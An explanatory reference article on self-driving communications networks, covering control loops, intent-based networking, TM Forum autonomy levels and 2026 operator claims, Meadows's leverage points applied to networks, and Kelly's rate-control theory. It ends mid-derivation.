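# Goals and parameters in self-driving networks: how the choice of objective shapes what a network does

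## What is a self-driving network, and who gives it its goals?

A self-driving network is a communications network that measures its own state and reconfigures itself with little human intervention. Telephone companies and their suppliers usually call this an "autonomous network". People still set the network's goals and choose many of the numbers that determine how quickly and how strongly it reacts. The systems scientist Donella Meadows ranked the places to intervene in a system by how much they can change it, and she put goals well above numbers. If her ranking applies to networks, changing a network's goal should affect its behavior more than adjusting how it pursues that goal. Judging this claim requires distinguishing goals from numbers, which takes some care because goals usually contain numbers too.

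Any large network needs constant adjustment. A mobile operator runs thousands of base stations, which connect phones by radio, and the links and routers that carry data between those stations and the rest of the internet. Each piece of equipment has settings that control things like which path traffic takes, how much power an antenna radiates, or what traffic is refused. Network management means choosing these settings and revising them when demand shifts or something breaks. *Workshop on Self-Driving Networks*, a report by the computer scientists Feamster and Rexford on a February 2018 meeting at Princeton, divides this work into collecting data from the network, analysing it, and deciding whether and how to change the configuration. Operators at that time did these steps separately and on different timescales, often by hand and on intuition.

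### The control loop

In a closed control loop, instruments take a measurement, and software compares it with a goal, chooses a change and makes it. The instruments then measure again, so the effect of one change informs the next, and the loop repeats without waiting for a person. A script that turns down every antenna at midnight is automation but not a closed loop, because it doesn't check how the change affected people still using their phones.

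Take a single mobile cell, the patch of ground that one antenna covers, with a controller that can change the antenna's transmit power. More power generally gives phones in the cell a stronger signal and faster downloads. It also costs electricity and spills interference into the cells next door. Suppose the operator wants an average download speed of 20 megabits per second, and every fifteen minutes the controller applies this rule:

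new power = old power + gain × (target speed − measured speed)

If the gain is 0.25 and the measured speed is 16, the rule adds 0.25 × (20 − 16) = 1 decibel. That is about 26 per cent more power, so an antenna radiating 10 watts goes up to 12.6 watts. If the measured speed is 18 fifteen minutes later, the rule adds another half a decibel. If a crowd then goes home and the speed rises above 20, the bracket becomes negative and the rule lowers the power.

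The gain and the fifteen-minute interval are parameters, numbers that set how strongly or how fast a controller acts. Average download speed is the metric, the measured quantity by which the operator judges whether the cell meets its goal. If the antenna may never exceed 40 watts, that is a constraint, a limit that any solution must respect whatever the effect on speed. The objective is the quantity that engineers build a controller to maximise or minimise. In this cell, it is the gap between target and measured speed.

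Engineers often call the transmit power a parameter because it is a number in a configuration file, but in this loop the controller sets it rather than a person, recalculating it four times an hour.

The same quantity can also be an objective in one instruction and a constraint in another. One operator might make speed the objective, asking a cell for the fastest possible downloads on no more than 20 watts. Another might make speed a constraint, asking for the lowest power that keeps the average speed above 20 megabits per second. On a quiet night, the first cell will keep transmitting at or near 20 watts to give a handful of phones more speed than they can use, while the second will reduce its power.

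### From autonomic networks to intent

Engineers tried to automate this kind of work well before anyone spoke of self-driving networks. One approach was policy-based management, in which staff write rules that pair an event and a condition with an action, such as "if dropped calls exceed 2 per cent, raise the power by 1 decibel". Another was autonomic networking, which aimed at networks that manage themselves, though even these networks needed outside guidance about their purpose. *Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315; Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "intent" to autonomic networking. An earlier document in the RFC series defined intent as "an abstract, high-level policy used to operate the network".

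The fullest early account of the "self-driving network" is Feamster and Rexford's *Why (and How) Networks Should Run Themselves* (2017). They argued that researchers kept refining individual protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data, while whole networks had grown too complicated to model with the equations behind those refinements. Measurement was also separate from control, so a human operator had to connect the two. They proposed giving the network a high-level goal, such as one for performance or security, and having software work out from it what to measure, what to infer and what to do.

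Congestion is their worked example. Each link in a network has a load *u* and a capacity *c*. The operator asks for routes that minimise the sum, over all links, of *f*(*u*/*c*), where *f* is a convex function that rises more and more steeply as a link fills up. If *f* squares its input, two half-full links of equal capacity give a sum of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, whereas one full link and one empty link give 1, so minimising the sum spreads traffic out. The operator also specifies constraints, such as a limit on the length of any path. The load on a link depends on how much traffic enters the network at each point bound for each exit, and on what fraction of it the routing sends over that link. Software can therefore work out from the objective that it must measure the traffic and adjust the routing.

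Feamster and Rexford also let the software set the parameters that control how often and how precisely the network measures, and how often it moves traffic. People write the objective and the constraints, or pick them from a library, and rarely change lower-level settings. The 2018 workshop report divided the work in the same way. It said that "A self-driving network needs to know what to optimize", and that administrators would continue to decide which performance or security metrics matter for which traffic, on a slower timescale than the control loop. It made an exception for some security incidents, where a person may need to be involved in the decision to cut off a customer or a machine.

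Intent-based networking applies the same idea from the operator's side. Clemm and colleagues define intent as a set of operational goals for a network to meet and results for it to produce, which the operator declares "without specifying how to achieve or implement them". One of their examples is an instruction to maximize the network's utilisation, even if delay and data loss increase, unless service levels have fallen 20 per cent or more from their historical average. Another is to keep a given customer's traffic away from a particular vendor's equipment, even if service suffers. Giving an interface an IP address does not count as intent, because it is device configuration. A rule to send an alert whenever the use of an interface passes a threshold does not count either.

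The first and last of these examples both contain a threshold. In the intent, the 20 per cent figure is a constraint because it rules out outcomes the operator will not accept. In the alert rule, the threshold only determines when software acts, and a reader could not tell from the rule what the operator hoped to achieve. This matters when rules conflict. Suppose one rule raises the cell's power when calls drop and another lowers it when a neighbouring cell suffers interference. If both fire at once, neither rule determines which should take priority. Clemm and colleagues observe that such conflicts need a user, or some logic outside the policy system, to resolve them, because the intent behind the rules is unknown.

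An intent also stays in force after the operator has stated it. The system keeps comparing the intended state with the actual one and corrects any difference. A gradual departure from what the operator asked for is called "intent drift". This is the same control loop as in the mobile cell, except that the target is a statement of purpose instead of 20 megabits.

Clemm and colleagues write in RFC 9315 that networks, even autonomic ones, are "not clairvoyant". A network cannot work out on its own which goals its operator has or which services the operator means to support, so someone has to specify them. For example, the traffic passing through a cell does not reveal whether its owner would rather save electricity or serve a farmhouse at the edge of coverage. The RFC is the consensus of a research group, not a binding standard, and it acknowledges a looser usage in which "intent" means little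 more than a declarative interface to a controller. Under either definition, someone still has to give the network its goals.

### Six levels of autonomy

TM Forum, an association of telecoms operators and their suppliers, pioneered the industry's work on autonomous networks in 2019, according to *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks* (2025). Its scale of six levels borrows its shape from the one for self-driving cars. In the wording that Webb (2025), in *A regional guide to autonomous networks progress*, gives for TM Forum, the levels come to roughly this:

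| Level | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Helps with monitoring; people carry out every task that responds to events |
| 1 | Assisted | Runs a specific, repetitive subtask that staff configured beforehand |
| 2 | Partial | Runs closed loops for particular units, in certain conditions, on fixed rules |
| 3 | Conditional | Senses changes in real time and adjusts itself in certain domains, under policies that staff can reprogram |
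| 4 | High | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several domains, with service and customer experience as the guide |
| 5 | Full | Runs closed loops across multiple services and domains and over the whole life cycle |

A domain is a part of the network with its own equipment, such as the radio access network (RAN), which connects phones to base stations. The cell controller described above, with its fixed rule and gain, would be at about Level 2.

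*ANI-Gamut* (2026) summarises the scoring method behind the levels. Assessors ask whether staff or the system is in charge of each of five activities: awareness, analysis, decision, execution and intent. The first four make up the control loop. At Level 4, the system handles the whole loop while people and machines share intent, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026). In practice, this means that a person chooses the objective and the software decides how to meet it. Software sets its own intents only at Level 5.

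Level 5 is hard to reconcile with the argument in RFC 9315. If a network cannot discover its operator's purpose, a Level 5 system that writes its own intents must derive them from something a person supplied earlier, such as a contract, a budget or a business plan. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a paper from the mobile operator alliance NGMN, describes a milder version of this at lower levels. AI agents often receive a long-lived intent, such as maintaining a delay of 15 milliseconds, and turn it into short-lived goals that change with circumstances. The industry now looks to language models to do this translation. Software may come to set more and more of the intermediate goals while people still supply the first one.

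An operator that announces Level 4 has usually reached it for only one job. TM Forum's table marks Level 4 as applying to "select scenarios", and Telecoms Tech News explains that a scenario is one type of operational work in one domain, such as fault management in the RAN. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) likewise finds that a single number is often insufficient, because domains and processes advance at different rates.

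### What operators run in 2026, and what they plan

In June 2026 NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, earned a Level 4 validation from TM Forum for protecting speeds on its fixed wireless service, which covers 800,000 homes and businesses. The system deals mainly with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and causes interference. Ericsson (2026), which supplied the system, describes an AI agent that turns service intents into tasks, monitors the network, predicts degradation, isolates the cause, and then chooses and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback. No person intervenes "in the standard operational flow", which leaves non-standard events to staff. The announcement calls the gain to customers significant but gives no figures for it.

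Other operators have reported results from live networks, though these are mostly their own claims. T-Mobile's chief technology officer said the company's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026 to keep as many customers connected as possible, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. China Mobile credits Level 4 in its operations centres with cutting average repair times by 30 per cent. Verizon is at an earlier stage. It has demonstrated AI-based cell shaping and traffic steering on a live network and now plans to roll out Ericsson's RAN controller nationwide. Level 4 is its longer-term objective, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout*.

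TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026, and 81 per cent of operators were aiming for Level 4 or above by 2030, Telecoms Tech News reports. Not every validation means Level 4. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, an analysis of self-assessments by 45 operators between 2024 and 2026, mentions validated scores of 3.6 and 3.8. Operators rated themselves at 3.9 on average for energy efficiency but only 1.9 for managing changes to equipment and configuration. Bain, a consultancy that works with TM Forum on the scoring tool, blames old support systems and equipment from many vendors. Energy efficiency may also score higher because energy use is a single number that a controller can minimise, while the success of an upgrade is harder to express as a single number.

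Estimates for whole networks are lower, and they vary. NGMN puts most operators at Level 2 or 3 and calls Level 4 an aspiration for the next few years. A TM Forum survey of 125 people in 80 companies, reported by Fierce Network, found 21 per cent at Level 3 or above overall. TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*, an account of research by the mobile industry's trade body, says more than two thirds of operators have not got past Level 2. Accenture's figures are lower still, with 79 per cent at Level 0 or 1. Some of the variation must come from how the levels are measured, since TM Forum found its own evaluation tool excessively subjective. None of these estimates puts the typical operator near Level 4 across its whole network.

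The industry's forecasts also deserve some suspicion. In the survey that Webb reported in June 2025, 46 per cent of respondents said their company was aiming for Level 3 in 2026, and another 23 per cent said Level 4. Together, 69 per cent were aiming for Level 3 or higher, but TM Forum's March 2026 report found that 21 per cent had reached it. The samples differ and the year had barely begun, but a gap that large is hard to explain by sampling.

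Some people in the industry dispute whether automating one job should count as Level 4. Executives at Blue Planet, a software vendor, told Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) that operators claim Level 3 or 4 in public, but that one very large North American carrier privately admits to being between Levels 1 and 2. Blue Planet sells automation across the whole network, so it benefits from the stricter reading, though the surveys broadly support it. Analysys Mason's *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* (2026) found many operators stuck with AI trials that look compelling in controlled settings but cannot move into live production. TeckNexus, a research firm that tracks 50 operators, found that even the more advanced ones still have a person review exceptions.

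## What does Meadows's ranking say about parameters and goals?

Donella Meadows trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Jay Forrester, who built some of the first computer simulations of companies, cities and the world economy. She was the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a simulation named World3 to explore how population and industry could outgrow what the planet can support. In a meeting about the new global trade regime of the 1990s, she grew annoyed at how weak the proposed controls were, walked to a flip chart and listed nine places to intervene in a system. She ranked numbers, such as taxes and subsidies, last and goals second. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997) reprints the article that first explained the list. Her 1999 essay, *Leverage Points*, expanded it to twelve.

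Meadows defined a leverage point as a place in a complex system, such as a company, a city or a living body, where a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything. Forrester liked to say that people often know intuitively where a leverage point is but push it in the wrong direction.

### A bathtub with a goal

Meadows explained her list with a bathtub. The water in the tub is a stock, an amount that builds up or runs down over time. The tap adds to it and the drain takes from it. Someone running a bath has a level in mind, watches the water, and turns off the tap when it reaches that level. Systems analysts call this a negative feedback loop because it shrinks the gap between the actual and the desired level. The controller that adjusts an antenna's power to reach 20 megabits per second works the same way.

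If the bather wants 150 litres and the tap delivers 10 litres a minute, the bath takes 15 minutes to fill. Opening the tap to 20 litres a minute cuts this to seven and a half minutes, but the bather still turns it off at 150 litres. A bather who wants only 100 litres stops at 100 at either flow rate. The flow rate is a parameter, and here it affects only how quickly the water reaches the level that the goal determines. Whether a network behaves like this is partly a mathematical question.

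The goal is also the only part of the system that an onlooker cannot see. Meadows remarked that an extraterrestrial watching the tub would need a while to work out that the person at the taps was comparing the water level with a target level in their head.

### The twelve places

Meadows numbered her places from 12, the weakest, to 1, the strongest. Some of the examples below involve packets, the small units in which networks carry data.

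| Rank | Place to intervene | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes and standards | Change the gain or a timer in an antenna's power controller |
| 11 | The size of buffers, relative to the flows through them | Give a router more memory for packets that are waiting to leave |
| 10 | The physical structure of stocks and flows | Change the topology by laying a new link between two cities |
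| 9 | The length of delays, relative to how fast the system changes | Measure download speeds every minute instead of every fifteen |
| 8 | The strength of negative feedback loops | Make senders slow down more sharply when they detect congestion |
| 7 | The gain around positive feedback loops | Make senders wait longer before resending lost packets, which add to the congestion |
| 6 | The structure of information flows | Have routers warn senders of a growing queue before any packets are lost |
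| 5 | The rules, such as incentives, punishments and constraints | Reserve capacity for emergency calls, or charge more at busy hours |
| 4 | The power to add, change or self-organise structure | Let software set up new connections and control loops by itself |
| 3 | The goals of the system | Minimise energy use instead of maximising speed |
| 2 | The mindset or paradigm from which the goals and rules arise | None |
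| 1 | The power to transcend paradigms | None |

Most of these network examples are illustrations with no published source. *On Analyzing Self-Driving Networks* (Yaqoob, Usama and colleagues, 2018) connects delays, information flows, rules and goals to self-driving networks, but only in general terms, so the specific changes in those rows are also illustrations. The top two rows have no example because they concern how people think. A paradigm might be the shared belief that more traffic is always better, and transcending paradigms means holding any such belief loosely. *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?*, which sorts councils' plans by Meadows's levels, leaves out the top level because local government is unlikely to intervene there. A network operator seems just as unlikely to do so.

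### Why numbers come last and goals come third

Meadows compared changing a parameter to adjusting how far and how fast someone turns a tap, which leaves the system's physical structure, information and goal as they were. Her example was the US national debt. Congress and the president argue over tax and spending figures, but the debt keeps growing under either party, only at different rates. Changing a parameter rarely stops a system that is growing out of control or steadies one that swings wildly. Even so, she guessed that about 95 per cent of people's attention goes to parameters. Replacing staff belongs in the same category, because the new people still follow the same information and goal.

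Meadows thought leverage rises as one moves from the physical parts of a system to information and control. She illustrated this with a housing estate where some electricity meters were in the basement and others in the front hall. Households with the meter in the hall used 30 per cent less electricity. The visible meter created a new feedback loop, rather than adjusting an existing one, by sending information where it had not gone before. A router that warns senders about its queue does something similar. Meadows introduced the example with "the story goes", so it is closer to folklore than to data. She had firmer figures for a 1986 US rule that made factories publicly report their emissions of hazardous air pollutants. Emissions fell 40 per cent by 1990, though she didn't separate the rule's effect from other changes in those years.

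Goals rank above all of this because people adjust everything lower on the list to serve them. If a company aims to control more and more of a market, its investments, its rules and even its capacity to reorganise itself will come to serve that goal. Meadows's 1999 essay uses Ronald Reagan as an example of one person changing a goal. Reagan said repeatedly that the aim was to get government off people's backs, and public debate shifted to match.

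Bringing the rest of a company or a country into line with a new goal takes years of persuasion, but a self-driving network can do much of this in software. In Feamster and Rexford's design, the software derives its measurements and routes from the objective, so a new objective changes them all. Meadows's reasoning may therefore fit such a network better than it fits the economies and governments she wrote about.

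Her reasons for ranking some places low apply less well to networks. She wrote that the length of a delay "would be a high leverage point" if delays were easier to change, but a power station takes years to build and a child takes years to grow up. She thought changing the size of a buffer could have almost magical effects, but buffers are usually physical and hard to change, like the reservoir behind a dam. In a network, many delays and buffers are settings. An engineer can shorten a measurement interval or cap a router's queue in seconds, though light will still need about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres of fibre. A place that ranks low only because it is hard to change should rank higher in a network where it is easy to change.

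### Meadows's exceptions

Meadows was more cautious about her ranking than many people who cite it. In 1997 she called it an invitation to think more broadly about change and warned that generalising about complex systems is dangerous. In 1999 she called the list tentative and its order "slithery", because every item has exceptions that could move it up or down. She had already revised the order once. In the Nonprofit Quarterly version, she treated delay as a kind of number and put it at the very bottom, but she moved it three places up in the 1999 essay.

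Some numbers are an exception because they set off something higher on the list. A birth rate or an interest rate, for example, sets the gain of a positive feedback loop, in which growth feeds further growth. If a modeller keeps raising the growth rate of capital in the world model, the economy eventually stops growing smoothly and begins to oscillate. A slight further increase gives the oscillation a double beat, and another makes it chaotic. Meadows added that this happens only at unrealistic settings, equivalent to an economy that doubles within a year.

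Delay is the most common of these critical numbers. In an old London hotel, Meadows once used a shower that took at least a minute to respond to the tap, and she kept overcorrecting from hot to cold and back. A network controller that acts on old measurements can do the same, raising an antenna's power because of congestion that has already cleared, then lowering it just as the next crowd arrives. Still, Meadows thought critical numbers were rarer than people suppose, because most systems have evolved or been designed to stay out of sensitive ranges. That fairly describes a mature controller that engineers have tested for years, but it is a less safe assumption for a new controller or for software that changes its own timers.

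Another exception is that a goal can itself be a parameter. Meadows wrote in 1997 that "system goals are parameters that can make big differences", so the top and bottom of her list overlap. Her standard example is the thermostat, whose setting is both a number on a dial and the goal of the heating system. Similarly, the 20 megabits per second in the antenna's controller is a number in a configuration file, and changing it to 15 changes what the controller aims for.

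The 1999 essay partly resolves this by separating the goal of a single loop from the goal of a whole system. Changing a thermostat setting is a good way to warm a room, but Meadows reserved third place for larger goals, such as a corporation's drive to grow. Much of what engineers call an objective is smaller than what Meadows called a goal. The speed target of one cell ranks some way below third place. Replacing speed with energy use as the target across a national network comes closer, but the software still does not optimise the operator's reason for running the network, which may be profit or market share.

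She also warned that a system's goal may differ from the one its owners announce. In *Thinking in Systems*, published in 2008 after her death, she advises readers to deduce a system's purpose from its behavior. A government that proclaims its concern for the environment but spends almost nothing on it has some other purpose. An operator might promise good service for everyone while its controller maximizes average speed. If service to a farmhouse at the edge of coverage gets slower every year, average speed is the real goal. Rewriting the promise would not change how the network behaves unless the controller's objective also changed.

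Meadows also wrote that the higher the leverage point, the more the system will resist changing it. Any resistance to a new network objective would come from people, such as sales staff whose bonuses depend on the old one, rather than from the software.

### The ranking applied to self-driving networks

Yaqoob and colleagues describe their paper as the first to consider formal systems-thinking tools for self-driving networks. They treat the internet as a "complex adaptive social system", in which the effects of each intervention have further effects and a cause may be far from its consequence. More automated control loops will make these effects harder to trace. To decide where to intervene, they use Meadows's ranking, in which tuning parameters typically achieves little, improving information flows and changing rules achieves more, and changing goals and mindsets achieves most. They therefore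 argue that people need to state more clearly what a self-driving network is for.

That argument takes up a few sentences of a short position paper. It relies on Meadows's essay, and the paper includes no experiment or simulation to support it. The paper's five questions for the networking community include which interventions in self-driving networks are likely to have high leverage, and a tested ranking would already have answered that.

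Their better argument for stating goals is that people who use and run the internet want incompatible things. Some want privacy, while others want to identify whoever is at the other end, and what suits one part of a network can harm the whole. No network can satisfy everyone, so someone has to say whom it will serve. This argument doesn't depend on Meadows's ranking and would hold even if goals had no more leverage than parameters such as timers.

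Yaqoob and colleagues depart from Meadows on delay without mentioning it. They recommend minimising delays in sharing information and treat this as an improvement to information flows. Meadows ranked delays and information flows separately, and she warned that a delay can be too short as well as too long, because a controller that responds instantly overreacts to every jump. An antenna controller that measured speed each second would readjust whenever a phone started or finished a video.

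Two of the paper's examples don't fit Meadows's ranking well. Engineers who enlarge router buffers to avoid losing packets can cause bufferbloat, in which packets wait so long in the queue that the connection becomes sluggish. Adding a link to a network can reduce its overall performance, an effect called Braess's paradox. Yaqoob and colleagues present both as fixes that backfire and don't place them on Meadows's list, but a buffer belongs at level 11 and a link at level 10, both near the bottom. Because these changes can still do a lot of damage, they fit Forrester's remark about pushing in the wrong direction better than the idea that changes low on the list have little effect.

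### Does the order reverse in networks?

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, claims in an undated note that the effective leverage points in a network are exactly the inverse of Meadows's list. He compares trying to change a network's paradigms, objectives or rules to pushing a fog bank. In his view, small parameters, such as the rate of return on a rental property, are "everything" because there is nothing above them that they must conform to. If this were true of communications networks, operators should adjust gains and timers and leave the objective alone.

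But Downes uses the word "network" in a special sense, which he explains in his blog post *Networks and Systems* (2014). A system has a purpose and each of its parts has a specific role, whereas a network has no purpose or fixed roles. The parts of a network change one another as they interact, and any direction the whole takes emerges from those interactions. A desktop computer is one of his examples of a system, and the internet is his example of a network. In another note, he adds that people typically design systems, while networks organise themselves.

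By these definitions, a self-driving network that belongs to one operator is a system, because engineers design it, its routers and antennas have particular jobs, and the operator sets its goals. The reversal doesn't apply to such a network, but it may apply to the internet as a whole, which joins a vast number of separately run networks and has no owner to set a goal for all of them. Anyone who wants to change how traffic crosses the internet must work through the prices and settings of many companies.

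Downes takes a milder position in another undated note, about an article's list of ways to change a system. He calls the list a good one but advises readers who care about networks to stop using it when they reach items three to one. He doesn't name the list, but in Meadows's twelve those items are goals, paradigms and the power to transcend paradigms, which his networks lack. This position is easier to defend than the first. If a network has no goal, nobody can intervene by changing its goal, but that is no reason to reverse the order of the other nine items.

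Downes's deeper objection, in the 2014 post, is that people mostly invent a system's purpose after the fact, so it isn't part of the mechanism. This is persuasive for an ecosystem, but a controller's objective is a formula that the software uses to choose its next action, and deleting it would stop the controller. Downes also observes that the factors on the list are the ones that neural network algorithms adjust mathematically. A trained neural network does depend on many small numbers, but the training algorithm picks them to reduce an error that people have defined, so even these parameters are chosen to meet a higher-level goal.

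### Tests of the ranking in other fields

Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, points out that other writers have cited Meadows's list thousands of times, and some have extended it, but no one has formally validated it. Meadows supported the order with argument, long experience and feedback from colleagues. Murphy also objects that leverage depends on who is acting. A policymaker can change a rule far more easily than a student activist can, so the activist may do better with a smaller change within reach. Similarly, an engineer on a night shift can change a timer but can't decide whether rural customers matter more than urban ones. The engineer might still influence that decision, for instance by adding rural speeds to the report that managers read. Murphy calls leverage "fractal" because there are leverage points for reaching other leverage points.

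*Stop Using Leverage Points*, a practitioner's newsletter essay, criticizes the leverage metaphor. A lever suggests a push at one end and a result at the other, whereas the systems Meadows described run in loops. The essay describes a development agency that hired a university to map an African country's systems, including their feedback loops. The researchers identified the most influential variables, but to make them usable, they removed each one from the map and drew a straight chain of effects from it. A network operator could make the same mistake by treating the effects of a new objective as a straight chain. Customers respond to the service that the objective produces, and their response changes the traffic the network has to carry.

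Applied researchers have mostly used the list to sort interventions. Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, reviewed 301 empirical studies of ways to make food and energy systems more sustainable. They grouped Meadows's twelve places into four sets of three, from parameters through feedbacks and design to intent, which covers goals and paradigms. Parameters accounted for 41 per cent of the interventions, feedbacks for 17, design for 37 and intent for 5. The share for parameters is well below Meadows's 95 per cent, even though the category includes buffers and physical structure. However, what researchers study may differ from what governments attend to.

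The review assumes the order of Meadows's list, so it cannot confirm it. Some of its results even seem to favor parameters over goals. Where studies reported or expected lower emissions or more efficient technology, most interventions targeted parameters. Where the outcome was a shift in norms or paradigms, more than half targeted intent. But the review covers too few studies of intent to show whether new goals would have cut emissions further. Dorninger and colleagues accept that parameters matter for concrete results, but argue that a system's intent and design limit how far anyone inside it can change them. The mobile cell whose goal is the fastest possible downloads has this problem, since no adjustment of its gain will make it save power on a quiet night.

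Tuning parameters can also make a later change of goal easier. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, cites work suggesting that shallow interventions build support for deeper ones over time.

Computer models permit a stricter test, because a researcher can change one thing and run the model again. Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017), in *Controlling complex policy problems*, used this approach on World Dynamics, the Forrester model that preceded World3. They calculated that controlling 53 per cent of its variables would be enough to steer the whole model to any chosen final state. They then ranked the variables by their importance for control, and found that high-ranked variables had a significantly larger impact on the model's behavior than low-ranked ones. Leverage in the model is therefore uneven, but the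 study ranked individual variables rather than kinds of intervention, so it neither supports nor contradicts Meadows's placing of goals above parameters.

An experiment on World3 itself comes closer to testing the claim about numbers. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a program to vary 35 of the model's parameters, at first between half and one and a half times their starting values. The program kept the values that best matched real data from the past 50 years. The match improved by 18 per cent over the original standard scenario, but the model still overshot and collapsed. Most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. Meadows would have predicted this result, but the program searched for settings that fit the past, so it could have missed settings that prevent a collapse.

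In the older World3 scenarios that Nebel and colleagues describe, doubling the initial stock of non-renewable resources and adding recycling only changed the cause of the collapse from scarcity to pollution. Under very optimistic assumptions about technology, population levelled off and the collapse moved to the end of the simulated period. Only the "stabilized world" scenario avoided collapse. In the version from the 2004 edition of *The Limits to Growth*, couples aim for two children, societies stop raising their target for industrial output per person, and technology improves. The first two changes are new goals, and the modellers entered them as numbers, so the scenario supports both Meadows's ranking and her exception to it.

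However, Vermeulen and de Jongh reported in 1976 that changing certain World3 parameters by 10 per cent was enough to alter the model's output qualitatively, according to Duplessix (2021) in *Validity and Robustness of System Dynamics Global Models*. If so, small parameter changes can matter a great deal in the model that shaped Meadows's thinking. But Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021) write in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model* that early analyses of this kind, the 1976 study in particular, led to some incorrect conclusions because they assessed the input parameters too generically.

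A network is much easier to experiment on than the world economy. An engineer can replay the same day's traffic through a simulator, once with a new gain and once with a new objective, and compare what each user receives. Making that comparison fair is harder, because Meadows defines leverage as a small change with a large effect but provides no way to tell whether switching the objective from average speed to energy use is a bigger change than adjusting a gain by 10 per cent.

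## Why can a new objective do what tuning cannot?

For one control problem, mathematicians have proved that the gain has no effect on where the network ends up, so nobody has to weigh a new objective against a new gain. The problem is how fast each computer should send data when many computers share the same links. Frank Kelly and his colleagues at Cambridge worked out much of the theory in the late 1990s. It is the strongest support in networking for Meadows's claim about goals, and it also shows when the claim is wrong.

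### Sharing links as an optimisation problem

A flow is a stream of data from one computer to another, and its route is the set of links it crosses. The combined rate of the flows on a link cannot exceed the link's capacity. Many combinations of rates stay within that limit, so an engineer needs a way to rank them.

Network utility maximisation ranks them with utility functions. Each user has a formula, U(x), for the value of receiving data at rate x. The problem is then to choose the rates that

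maximise the sum of U(x) over all users, with the total rate on every link no higher than its capacity.

Feamster and Rexford's congestion example has a similar form, but their software chose routes, while here the routes are fixed and the senders choose rates.

The theory assumes that each user's utility rises with speed, but that each extra megabit adds less than the one before. This property, called strict concavity, guarantees that only one combination of rates is best.

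A computer that knew every link, route and utility function could calculate that combination directly. But nobody knows all of this about a network as large as the internet, as the Indian Institute of Science course notes *Lecture-24* point out, so the senders need a rule that works with the little they can observe.

### Prices and the rate-control rule

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed a rule of this kind. Every link has a price that rises with the traffic on it. The price need not involve money. A link can express it by marking a fraction of the packets that pass through, and the price of a route is the sum of the prices of its links. Each sender then keeps adjusting its rate:

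change in rate = gain × (weight − rate × route price)

The weight is a constant that pushes the rate up. The amount of marked traffic per second, which is the rate multiplied by the route price, pushes the rate down. The rate stops changing when the weight equals the amount of marked traffic per second.

Suppose one flow has a link to itself, and the link marks a fraction of packets equal to its load in megabits per second divided by 50. At 10 megabits per second, it marks 20 per cent of packets. The sender has a weight of 2 and a gain of 1, and it updates its rate once a second. If it starts at 5 megabits per second, the link marks 10 per cent of packets, so the marked traffic is 0.5 and the rate rises by 1 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.5, to 6.5. The rate then goes to 7.7 and 8.5, and levels off at 10, where the marked traffic is 10 × 0.2 = 2. With a gain of 2, the rate goes from 5 to 8, 9.4 and 9.9,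 and levels off at the same 10 megabits per second.

*Lecture-24* describes several ways for prices to reach the sender. Each packet can carry a field to which every link adds its price. A single bit is enough if links mark packets more often as their prices rise and the sender measures the share that arrive marked. Much of the internet uses an even cruder signal, in which a full buffer drops a packet and the sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion. In all these schemes, a link needs to track only its total load, not individual flows.

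### Why the gain drops out

A rate stops changing when the right-hand side of the rule is zero. The gain multiplies the whole bracket, so as long as the gain is positive, the right-hand side is zero only when the bracket is. That happens when

rate = weight ÷ route price

and the gain has disappeared. The antenna controller from the start of this reference behaves in the same way. Its power stops changing when the measured speed is 20 megabits, whether the gain is 0.25 or 0.5, unless it reaches the 40-watt limit first.

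This algebra locates the resting point, or equilibrium, but doesn't prove that the network will reach it. The proof in Kelly, in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, treats the problem as climbing a hill. Each point on the hill is a combination of rates, and its height is the sum of every user's weight × log(rate), minus a cost of congestion that grows with the load on each link. When the senders follow the rule, the height increases at a speed of

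the sum over all senders of gain × (weight − rate × route price)² ÷ rate.

A square is never negative, so the network climbs until every bracket is zero. Because the functions are concave, the hill has only one top. The gain is in the formula for the speed of the climb but not in the formula for the height, so changing it can't move the top. Kelly (2003, *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*) adds that gains can differ between senders and even vary with the state of the network without affecting the result.

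The weight is also a number in the rule, but it does appear in the height. Doubling it from 2 to 4 in the single-link example moves the equilibrium from 10 to 14.1 megabits. In Kelly's model, for any combination of positive rates, some choice of weights will produce it.

With fixed weights, the rule maximises logarithmic utilities. To maximise other utilities, each sender keeps resetting its weight to its current rate multiplied by the slope of its utility function at that rate. The network then moves towards the maximum of a different objective, which lies at a different set of rates.

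### Alpha-fairness in a network of two links

Mo and Walrand introduced a family of utility functions in 2000 that makes it easy to compare such hills:

U(x) = x^(1−α) ÷ (1−α), or log x when α = 1

The slope of this function, 1 ÷ x^α, is the value of a little extra speed. If one user has 1 megabit per second and another has 10, a little extra speed is worth the same to both when alpha is 0, ten times as much to the slower user when alpha is 1, and a hundred times as much when alpha is 2. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) describes alpha as a rate of exchange in this sense. It determines how much a better-off user can lose for each unit a worse-off user gains before the objective falls.

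Now take two links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. One long flow crosses both, and each link also carries a short flow of its own. Call the long flow's rate x. Leaving capacity idle would waste utility, so each short flow gets the remaining 1 − x. The objective is U(x) + 2U(1 − x), and at its maximum the slopes balance:

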